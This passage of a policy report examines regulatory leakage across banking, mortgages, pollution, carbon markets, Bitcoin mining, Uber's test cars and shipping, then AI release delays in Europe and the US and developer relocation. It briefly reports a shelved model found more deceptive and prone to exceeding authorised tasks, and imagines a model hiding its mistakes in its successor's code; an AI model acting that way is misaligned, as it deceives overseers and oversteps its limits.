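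When the rule cut regulated banks' lending by 1 percent, foreign branches increased theirs by about 3 percent. But the branches were much smaller, lending £630 million on average, compared with £9.5 billion for regulated banks. Across all banks, 1 percent of regulated lending was about £9.9 billion, and 3 percent of branch lending was about £3.3 billion. The leakage rate, meaning the share of the cut that branches offset, was therefore about 33 percent.

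Aiyar and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because companies could also borrow directly from banks abroad or sell bonds. But the FSA changed requirements bank by bank, and a bank may cut its lending more when its competitors don't face the same increase. A common rule for all banks could therefore have reduced lending less than these figures suggest.

Other regulated banks didn't noticeably fill the gap. The business went to branches that already had offices and customers in Britain and needed less capital for each loan. The study didn't measure whether the branches made worse loans, so it shows that business moved to lenders with less protection against losses, but not that those lenders were reckless.

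A follow-up study, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (2014), found that leakage came both from competing banks and from banking groups that moved loans from their subsidiary to their branch. It concluded that regulators in different countries would have to cooperate. The Basel III international banking rules now include such an arrangement. When one country raises the extra capital it requires during a lending boom, other countries apply the increase to their own banks' lending there.

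### American mortgages and non-bank lenders

After the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgage lending shifted from banks to lenders that don't take deposits and so fall outside most banking rules. These non-banks made about 30 percent of new mortgages in 2007 and 50 percent in 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of better online services.

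One study compared counties whose banks were more and less exposed to four burdens that fell mainly on banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier lending, and the closure of a lax regulator. In counties where the required build-up of capital was one standard deviation larger, non-banks gained an extra 3.4 percentage points of the mortgage market. The other three burdens had effects of 1.2 to 2 points.

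Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the whole market and removed one cause at a time. Regulation accounted for about 60 percent of the roughly 20-point gain, and online technology for about 30 percent. The model did not explain the rest.

The 60 percent is the share of the non-banks' growth that regulation caused. It isn't a leakage rate, which would be the share of the banks' lost lending that non-banks replaced. A leakage rate can't be calculated from market shares, because they always add up to 100 percent. If banks had stopped making a million loans and non-banks had replaced none of them, the non-banks' share would still have risen.

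People who borrowed from non-banks were only about 0.02 percentage points more likely to fall at least 60 days behind on their payments within two years than people who borrowed from banks, and they paid almost the same interest rates. But the comparison covers loans made from 2010 to 2013 that were eligible for sale to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages. Those companies set standards for the loans they buy, which limited how careless a lender could be. The comparison leaves out loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves less creditworthy borrowers. Non-banks had 75 percent of the market for those loans by 2015.

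Non-bank lenders may have been less sound than banks even if their loans were equally sound. Buchak and colleagues don't conclude whether the shift was harmful. Non-banks don't put insured deposits at risk, but they depend heavily on government guarantees to sell their loans.

That dependence also limited how much business could move to non-banks. A later paper by the same economists, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (2022), found that non-banks replaced banks in mortgages that were easy to sell, but much less in mortgages that the lender had to keep and finance itself.

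### Factories in counties with cleaner air

Since 1978, the US government has classified every county each year by whether its air meets national standards. A new polluting factory in a county that fails must install the cleanest equipment available, whatever the cost. In a county that passes, a large factory can negotiate over cost, and a small one may face no equipment rule at all.

Becker and Henderson's *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* used records of individual factories from 1963 to 1992. It found that stricter rules reduced the number of new factories in polluting industries by 26 to 45 percent compared with less regulated counties.

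This isn't a leakage rate either, because the comparison can't show whether companies moved factories or cancelled them. Suppose each group of counties would have gained 100 factories without the rules. If companies moved 20 from the strict counties to the others, the strict counties would gain 80 and the others 120, a gap of one third. If companies moved none but cancelled 33 in the strict counties, the strict counties would gain 67 and the others 100, also a gap of about one third. Leakage would be 100 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

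Some activity moved between firms within the same industry. Regulators concentrated on large factories, and production shifted towards small companies with a single site. Inspectors visited such sites once or twice a decade, if at all, according to Becker and Henderson's *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* (1997), an earlier draft of the published paper. The rules also exempted existing factories from the strictest requirements, which gave companies a reason to keep old, dirty equipment running. According to the published version, both responses made pollution worse.

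The factories moved to counties with cleaner air and fewer people, so each tonne of pollution probably did less harm, which raises the break-even leakage rate.

### Why carbon leakage has been lower than many feared

Governments have long worried that a carbon price would send heavy industry abroad, and economic models suggested that the problem could be serious. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, collected predictions from 25 modelling studies of markets in which companies trade permits to pollute. The predicted leakage rates averaged 27 percent and ranged from −8 to 90 percent. A negative rate means that emissions outside the market also fall, for instance because cleaner technology spreads.

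Studies of actual trade found much less of an effect. Chen and colleagues combined three of them and found no statistically detectable effect on trade between countries.

The low leakage figures partly reflect the protection governments gave to the industries most likely to leave. Most of the trade studies cover the early years of the EU's carbon market, when vulnerable companies received generous numbers of free permits. A stricter policy might have caused more leakage. Energy is also a small part of many companies' costs, and some could pass the carbon price on to customers. Demand and recessions affected trade more than the carbon price did.

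Two OECD working papers with wider coverage did find some leakage. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage* used data from 140 countries. It estimated that higher emissions abroad offset about 13 percent of the cuts that carbon prices achieved at cement and steel plants, though it calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Most cement and steel plants still paid no carbon price, according to *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing policies?* (2024), so production could move to many places without one.

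*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* studied 14 manufacturing industries in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3 percent, but the average was 14 percent because a few industries and countries had much higher rates. Leakage was highest in small economies that trade a lot and in industries such as basic metals, so the median could badly understate leakage among a country's steelmakers.

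Trade studies can also miss companies that keep their existing factories but build the next one elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found clear evidence of this shift in investment. French and German companies subject to the EU carbon market expanded more outside it, especially in industries that relied less on heavy equipment. China's regional carbon markets also pushed investment elsewhere, even though permits cost only about $5 a tonne. Leakage may therefore grow over decades as companies replace their factories.

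Electricity generation shifts to less regulated places more easily than steelmaking because power companies can use existing lines to buy from neighboring states. One model predicted a leakage rate of 45 percent for California's carbon market. Power companies in the north-eastern states bought more electricity from outside the regional market, mostly from gas plants. These imports replaced some coal power inside the market, so some generation moved to cleaner plants.

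### Where Bitcoin miners went after China's ban

Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to solve puzzles that secure the currency's records, and receive new coins in return. China had more than half of the world's mining when it banned it in May 2021, citing carbon emissions. Recorded mining there fell to zero in July and August before recovering somewhat.

The United States' share of world mining rose from 6.7 percent in October 2020 to 36.4 percent in August 2021, according to Fortune (2021). Kazakhstan's share rose from 3.6 to 18.1 percent and Russia's from 4.9 to 11.2 percent. Some of these gains didn't require miners to relocate, because when a country with half the market stops mining, every other country's share doubles even if no computers move. Russia's share slightly more than doubled, so it may have attracted few miners, but the American and Kazakh shares rose about fivefold.

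At first, the ban seemed to have made mining dirtier. Davies (2022) reports a study that found the renewable share of Bitcoin's electricity fell from an average of 41.6 percent in 2020 to 25.1 percent in August 2021, because miners had lost access to Chinese hydropower. Coal's share also fell, from 39 to 30 percent, but Kazakhstan's coal produced 50 percent more carbon per unit of energy than China's, and Kazakhstan's power stations were old. Each kilowatt-hour of mining therefore caused about 17 percent more carbon emissions after the ban, according to Fortune's (2022) account of the same study.

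Those figures describe the average electricity supply where miners operated. To judge the ban, we need to know which power stations produced less when the miners left and which produced more when they arrived elsewhere. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) examines this using electricity records from Chinese provinces and American states.

After the ban, electricity use in China's four main cryptocurrency-mining provinces fell by 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, or 0.59 percent of the national total, compared with the trend in other provinces. Power stations burned less fossil fuel, but there was little sign that hydropower, wind or solar output fell. Because the provinces sent their spare electricity to the rest of China, the hydropower that miners had been using wasn't wasted, and the ban cut China's emissions by about 3.8 million tonnes a month.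 Two large dams also opened in the region in June 2021, so it is harder to be sure how much of the fall in fossil power the ban caused.

The opposite happened in the United States. China exported more mining computers there, and many went to states such as Texas and Georgia, where miners were already established. Electricity use rose in the mining states, and old coal plants supplied most of the extra power. George and colleagues estimate that this movement offset 31 to 37 percent of the ban's effect.

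The full leakage rate is probably higher, because the calculation covers only China and the United States. Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose by about half as many percentage points as the American share. If its electricity use for mining also rose by about half as much, total leakage would be close to 50 percent, and emissions leakage would be higher still because of Kazakhstan's coal power. Even so, the ban probably reduced world emissions, at least for the first two years.

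The change in the energy mix also didn't last. According to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*, Bitcoin's power use rose by 38 percent in the 18 months to December 2025 but its emissions rose by 20 percent, so each unit of electricity produced about 13 percent less carbon than before.

Equipment can also move from one use to another without leaving the country. In September 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, voluntarily switched to a method of validating transactions that needs almost no computing power. Many of its miners then used their general-purpose graphics chips to mine other currencies. George and colleagues estimate that this cancelled about 30 percent of the energy saving. Bitcoin mining, which needs specialised chips, hardly changed.

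### Uber's move from California to Arizona

Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco on 14 December 2016 without the testing permit that California required. The permit cost $150, and twenty other companies had one. Permit holders had to report crashes and each time a human had to take over from the software. Uber argued that it needed no permit because an employee monitored each car. A week later California revoked the cars' registrations. Uber then sent the cars by lorry to Arizona, which required no special permit and whose governor, Doug Ducey, had invited the company.

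In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, near Phoenix. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the carmaker's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had reduced the number of employees in each car from two to one, and the one in this car was looking at her phone.

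The board named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors were Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The case is good evidence that a company may move to avoid even a rule that costs very little to follow, but weaker evidence that the move caused the death. California's permit didn't involve a detailed review of braking software. Uber got a California permit in March 2017 and tested there too, so the same accident could have happened in San Francisco. Arizona's light rules had also attracted Waymo, Google's sister company, which had a much better safety record. Arizona didn't ask either company how it would manage the risks, so it had little chance of spotting the difference between them before someone died. The board recommended that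 the state require a safety plan before testing.

Moving to Arizona gave Uber no lasting advantage. Ducey suspended its tests eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Arizona operation that May. In December 2020, Uber agreed to hand its self-driving division to its competitor Aurora and invest $400 million in that company. Waymo had opened a commercial ride service in the Phoenix suburbs in 2018, and in 2023 Uber began offering rides in Waymo's cars through its app.

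The crash also hurt more cautious companies. Toyota paused its tests on public roads. In an American Automobile Association survey, 73 percent of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, up from 63 percent a few months before the crash. A careless company can therefore harm its careful competitors even if it eventually loses to them.

### Ships that choose their own regulator

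Shipowners can choose their safety regulator, because international law gives that role mainly to the country where a ship is registered. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands accept ships whose owners have no other connection with them, and together they register more than two fifths of the world's shipping capacity. Owners use such registries for low taxes and cheaper crews as well as lighter rules, so the size of these fleets doesn't show how much shipping moved to avoid safety rules.

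In 1978, the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil off the coast of France. Although France couldn't choose a stricter regulator for passing ships, it could control which ships used its ports. In 1982, fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum, agreeing to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. Other regions later made similar agreements.

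Inspectors check a ship's documents, equipment and crew, and can detain it until the owner fixes serious faults. They apply the same international standards to ships from countries that never signed the relevant treaty, so an owner can't avoid them by registering there. The Paris group publishes white, grey and black lists of flag states based on how often it detains their ships. Ships from poorly ranked flag states face more inspections, and the group can ban a ship after repeated detentions.

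This reduces the value of a lax registry. Suppose skipping maintenance saves an owner $100,000 a year, and the ship earns $20,000 a day. Five days in detention would wipe out the saving, and a ban from European ports could cost far more. A registry that wants to attract good customers therefore has a reason to keep unsafe ships out. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have spent most of the past two decades on the white list, which shows that an open registry can be careful.

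Inspections only work on ships that need to use a strict port. A European inspector has little power over a tanker that passes the coast without stopping. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions. Many change flags often or sail under false ones, and they deliver to countries that don't enforce the sanctions.

### What made leakage high or low

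The estimates that can fairly be called leakage rates are these:

| What changed | Where the activity went | Leakage rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China banned cryptocurrency mining | United States only | 31–37% | George and colleagues |
| Britain raised banks' capital requirements | Foreign banks' branches in Britain | About 33% | Aiyar and colleagues |
| Ethereum stopped using energy-intensive mining | Other cryptocurrencies | About 30% | George and colleagues |
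| Countries tightened climate policy for manufacturers | Manufacturers abroad | Median 3%, average 14% | *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* |
| Countries raised carbon prices for cement and steel | Producers abroad | About 13% | *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk of carbon leakage* |

All of these figures are below the break-even rates of 45 and 80 percent in the earlier worked example, but that example used invented numbers. The rows also measure different things. The banking figure measures loans, while the climate figures measure emissions and so already account for how polluting the new producers were.

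The activities with the highest rates could move within months. A mining computer fits in a shipping container and needs only electricity and an internet connection. The foreign branches were already in Britain with money to lend, so they didn't have to move. AI data centres are harder to relocate than mining computers, but George and colleagues point out that companies can route computing work to data centres in other countries.

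For activity to shift, customers also need a close substitute for the original product. A company can usually replace a loan from a British bank with one from a French bank, and Californians can use electricity generated in Nevada. But American non-banks couldn't easily replace the mortgages that lenders had to keep on their own books.

Leakage does less harm when buyers can recognise a careless supplier and have a reason to avoid it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lose money on bad mortgages, so they check the loans they buy. An oil company that hires a tanker risks its cargo and reputation, and can look up the ship's inspection record. But a builder can't see how much carbon was emitted in making a steel beam, and wouldn't suffer much from it. Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car, wasn't Uber's customer. The catastrophes that frontier AI rules target would also mostly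 harm people who aren't the developer's customers. None of these studies measured how much buyers' knowledge changes leakage, so this explanation is less certain than the others.

Governments can also reduce leakage by covering more of the market. Across the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, bringing another 10 percent of the world's emissions under a carbon market lowered the predicted leakage rate by about 5 percentage points. The effect also depends on which countries join. In one model, the predicted leakage caused by European climate policy making firms less competitive fell from 28 to 3 percent if China took part.

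When other countries won't join, a government can apply its rule to foreign goods sold in its market. Port inspections work similarly for foreign ships. The EU makes importers pay for the emissions from producing 303 types of goods, including steel and cement, while it gradually stops giving its own producers free permits. Without the levy, those reforms would probably cause significant leakage of emissions to other countries, according to simulations in the OECD's *What to expect from the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism*. Bloomberg Tax's *Carbon Border Tax Reduces Global Emissions, Leakage, Says OECD* (2025) reports that the EU could eliminate leakage with the levy and other policy changes.

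A levy on imports protects producers only in the market that charges it. A European steelmaker that exports to Brazil still competes there with producers who pay no carbon price. Any market-access rule has the same limit, so its strength depends on how much a company would lose by staying out of that market.

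## Have rules delayed AI releases?

Privacy law has delayed some AI models in Europe by weeks or months and kept a few out altogether. There is no good evidence yet that an AI safety law has done the same, although the EU couldn't enforce its own until August 2026. The most powerful models of 2026 were held back mainly by their developers and the US government.

### How often models reach Europe late

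The most thorough count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. It covers 375 releases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

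| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came late or never, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases that came late or never, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Times the highest-ranked model came late | Once, by 71 days | Never |

Only one leading model arrived late, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. Europeans waited 71 days to use it in Anthropic's web app, but European software companies could build it into their own products from the first day. The 11 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how far Europe fell behind the best available AI, because it counts minor and leading models equally.

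The study found 68 delays and non-releases among 375 models. It apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both markets, because 68 is roughly 11 percent plus 7 percent of 375. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Since each of the 375 models could have launched in two markets, regulation was the main cause of a delay or non-release in about 7.5 percent of possible launches (56 of 750).

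GovAI's comparison with the United States can't detect a delay that also occurred there. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and needs four weeks of testing to satisfy a European rule. The study would record a 28-day delay if the developer released the model in America immediately and in Europe on 29 March, but no delay if it released the model everywhere on 29 March. A company that wants one worldwide launch may well choose to wait, so the study could miss much of the delay that safety testing causes.

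The study also covers only four companies, all with large legal departments. A smaller developer might stay out of Europe for longer, or might launch there without noticing it had a legal problem.

### Why privacy law caused most of the delays

GovAI found that data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models, likely in part because a photograph or voice recording can identify a person directly.

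Meta's releases show both problems. In June 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the company to postpone training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta put off launching its AI assistant in Europe. The assistant launched there in March 2025 but could only handle text. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models released in September 2024, let Europeans download the text models but not the ones that could also interpret images. Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere had built with the image models.

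The UK kept nearly the same data protection law after leaving the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Google's first chatbot, Bard, fits that explanation. Google released it in the US and UK on the same day in March 2023, but not in the EU until July, after the Irish regulator objected that Google had told it too little about privacy. As with medical devices in the United States, companies seem to have waited longest when they didn't know what the regulator would accept.

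When a well-known product did reach the EU late, the wait was often between two and five months:

| Product | US release | EU release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 114 days |
| Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app | March 2024 | May 2024 | 71 days |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 154 days |
| OpenAI's Sora, a video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 81 days |

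These cases became well known partly because the waits were long, so a typical delay may be shorter. Privacy law did not cause all of them, and Apple blamed a competition law. Fortune (2025) attributed delays to Sora and to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple to Europe's "stringent legal landscape", a phrase that covers rules with quite different aims.

Delays have become less common. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that was delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. It suggests this is because companies now have more experienced compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere, and because regulators have explained the law better. If so, much of the delay came from learning how to apply an old law to a new technology, and it faded much as the GDPR's effect on market concentration did.

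The EU may reduce the remaining barriers. In early July 2026, its parliament was considering changes that would make the data rules easier for AI developers to follow (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). But the EU was also reviewing its copyright rules, and a strict outcome could cause new delays.

### Has the EU AI Act delayed anything?

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model's release. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so the study covers their first ten months. During that time the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them, which gave companies less reason to postpone a launch. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

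Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and no developer appears to have publicly blamed the Act for withholding a frontier model since then. But only four months have passed, and a developer could be testing for longer before a worldwide launch without saying why.

That autumn, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the company gave it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). But in every country Anthropic was choosing who could use the model, so the wait is poor evidence that EU law delayed access.

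GovAI counts only public releases, but several of the strongest models of 2026 were never released publicly. It mentions Claude Mythos and two OpenAI models, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, which went only to approved organisations. As more models reach customers this way, the rate of late public releases will become a worse measure of what Europeans lack access to.

### Apple and the incentive to blame a rule

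The clearest case of a company withholding AI from the EU in 2026 involves competition law. On 8 June, Apple introduced Siri AI, its rebuilt voice assistant, and said European iPhones and iPads wouldn't get it with that year's software. It was the second such delay (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for the largest technology platforms, for delaying Siri AI in the EU. The DMA requires Apple to give competitors access to the same iPhone operating system features that its own services use. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) argues that other companies' assistants could then read a user's messages, make purchases and control other apps without adequate protection. Apple had proposed an intermediary program that would give competing assistants safer access, and wanted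 to introduce it over 18 months while Siri AI was already available.

The Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). Regnier called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only". The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* likewise states that the access rule doesn't prohibit any launch.

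The Commission is right about what the law says, but a rule can delay a product without banning it. If Apple launches Siri AI in Europe, it must also open the same features to competitors or risk a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. Apple may reasonably decide that launching on those terms isn't worthwhile.

Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026) explains that Siri AI was due to launch on European Macs because the Mac's operating system isn't one of the platforms covered by the DMA's gatekeeper rules. This supports Apple's claim that the DMA caused the delay. It also weakens Apple's claim that the danger is unacceptable, because, as Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* notes, Mac users can already install all sorts of software with broad access to their files.

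Apple also gains from keeping the dispute public, since disappointed customers may put pressure on Brussels. Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman sees the delay as an attempt to create that pressure, according to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026). In early October Gurman thought European users would have to wait at least five more months, until spring 2027, according to *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026). A week later Apple sounded friendlier and said it was working "constructively" with the EU, according to *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026). But it also left the EU out of the launch of HomeView, a tablet with a speaker.

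Other developers have similar reasons to blame regulation. It sounds better than admitting that a product is unfinished, that it doesn't work well in Polish, or that the company has too few chips to serve another 450 million people. This can bias GovAI's results, because a company's own statement is often the only public explanation of a delay. Company statements can also understate the role of regulation, since a developer that privately fears it has broken privacy law may cite language support instead.

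### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT is a rare chance to see what users do when a rule suddenly removes an AI product. On 31 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training.

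The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, of more than 8,000 professional software developers in Italy and other European countries. Because the ban was sudden and affected only Italy, a change among the Italians alone was probably due to it. The Italians' output fell by about 50 percent over the first two working days and then recovered.

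A fall of that size is hard to explain by the loss of ChatGPT alone, since the tool was only four months old. Even if half of Italian developers had relied on it, all of those developers would have had to stop working to produce that fall. Some may have spent those two days looking for a way around the block, and other events can easily disturb hourly output over such a short period.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and has more mixed results. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. Together, the two papers don't show that the ban greatly reduced Italy's output.

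The evidence on how people avoided the ban is more useful for judging a safety rule. In the first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy after the ban with a statistical stand-in built from other countries' data. They found a significant increase in Google searches for tools that bypass internet blocks and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Italians who got around the block this way kept using ChatGPT rather than moving to a less careful developer, but they went without whatever protection the regulator wanted for them. The data don't show how many people did this, so we can't calculate a leakage rate from them.

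A four-week ban on a product people already use also differs from a late release. People who relied on ChatGPT had a strong reason to get around the block, but fewer are likely to go to that trouble for a model they have never tried.

### Delays in the United States

No case is publicly known of California's SB 53 delaying a release since it took effect in January 2026. This is unsurprising, because the law lets developers publish the required report on the day they release the model. A short delay would also be hard to notice, because developers rarely announce launch dates months in advance, and no country has the same market without such a law for comparison.

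The US government has interrupted releases more abruptly. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Three days later the government ordered both models offline worldwide because someone claimed to have found a way round the safeguards, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) by the Brussels think tank CEPS. GovAI attributes the withdrawal to American export controls and suggests that US national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than European regulation does. By November, Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.2.

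The executive branch issued that order for particular models, so a developer couldn't have planned for it by reading a safety statute. It shows how quickly a government can stop a release, but not what routine compliance costs.

A US executive order also provides for the government to preview certain models before any other partner sees them. The preview is officially voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. If a preview takes two weeks and the developer is otherwise ready to launch, every other customer waits two weeks. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell which launches the preview affects.

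### Delays that developers choose

Developers have also held back models when no law required it. Anthropic judged the cybersecurity risks of Mythos too severe for a public release and at first shared the model only with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.

OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release in October 2026. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The company released another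 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

These delays aren't compliance costs if the companies would have accepted them anyway, but in practice voluntary and legally required delays are hard to tell apart. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so releasing a model in breach of that framework may also break the law. But the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the revenue from a leading model. OpenAI probably had stronger reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, such as the damage a deceptive product could do to its business.

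Companies also benefit from appearing careful, so their accounts of voluntary delays deserve the same caution as their complaints about regulation. They may also have commercial reasons to delay a model that fails safety tests. For example, an assistant that exceeds its instructions would annoy business customers even if it never did anything dangerous.

### Using a model before its release

A delay before public release doesn't stop a developer from using the model internally. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and immediately uses it to write code and run experiments. With its help, the company finishes a successor on 1 July. If a law requires three months of testing before each public release, customers get the first model on 1 April and the second on 1 October, each three months after the company could start using it.

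| | Company starts using it | Public release without the law | Public release with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 January | 1 January | 1 April |
| Second model | 1 July | 1 July | 1 October |

The public is now always three months behind, while the company's research continues at the same speed. Research might even speed up for a while, because computers that would have served customers are free for experiments. But the company earns less during the wait and may have less to spend on its next model.

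The testing period can still reduce the risk from internal use if the tests reveal a fault and the company acts on it. But by then the company could have been relying on the faulty model for weeks. For example, a model that hides its mistakes might already have written part of its successor's code.

SB 53 generally counts access by other companies as deployment, so a developer that shares a model with a few dozen partners for their own work would still have to publish its report, even though the public couldn't use the model. The developer could avoid that report by keeping the model entirely in-house.

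California's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use only partly fill this gap. A developer could start using a model internally just after filing one summary and release it ten weeks later, before the next summary is due. A rule could instead require certain tests before a developer's own staff use a model widely. That would address the danger earlier, but it would delay research as well as sales, so developers would probably resist it more than a rule that only delays the launch.

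## Can frontier developers relocate to escape safety rules?

A frontier developer can change its legal address fairly easily, but it would struggle to move its computers, staff and investors out of the United States. Even if it moved, it would still have to follow the rules of any market it sold in. No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved because of an AI safety law. Developers have gained more from lobbying, sometimes while warning that they or their investors would leave.

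Relocation is still a common fear. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* argued in March 2026 that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move their work to a country with fewer, though it names no developer that has. Companies can make such moves when they need only transport a lorryload of cars, as Uber did with its test cars, or file a registration form, as shipowners do with open registries.

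### What a company can move

Relocation can mean moving a headquarters, the computers that train a model, or the research staff. It can also mean leaving a market. Each of these avoids a different kind of rule.

| What the company moves | Rule it could avoid | Rule that would still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | One for companies based in a place | One on training, research or sales there |
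| Training | One on training models in a place | One on sales there |
| Research staff | One on research or internal use in a place | One on sales there |
| Sales, by leaving the market | A market-access rule | One on training or research there |

New York bans developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which gives companies a reason to do their research elsewhere. The EU's duties depend on where a company sells, so moving research doesn't avoid them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses rules that cover models trained in a country or by companies headquartered there. To avoid such a rule, a developer would have to move both its training and its headquarters.

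Reincorporating elsewhere is the cheapest way for a developer to move, but it does the least to escape safety rules. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* describes how Tesla and SpaceX reincorporated in Texas after it became easier to leave Delaware. A company that reincorporates can keep its offices where they are, and the move changes which state's law governs disputes between its managers and shareholders. The AI laws of California, New York and the EU don't depend on where a company is incorporated.

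### Where the computers are

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data).

American companies also control much of the computing capacity in other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including what was located abroad. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. So a developer that moved to Singapore might still rent its computers from a company in Seattle, which has to obey American law.

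A country that wanted to attract a frontier developer would need to build computing capacity very quickly. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

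Safety rules are unlikely to decide where companies invest in data centres. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modelled the returns on data centres and found that how quickly a site can get electricity matters most. Energy prices and tax incentives, the usual tools for attracting investment, were secondary. The paperwork for a safety law costs far less than either, so it would rarely change the decision, although a rule that delayed construction could.

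### Would a government let a developer leave?

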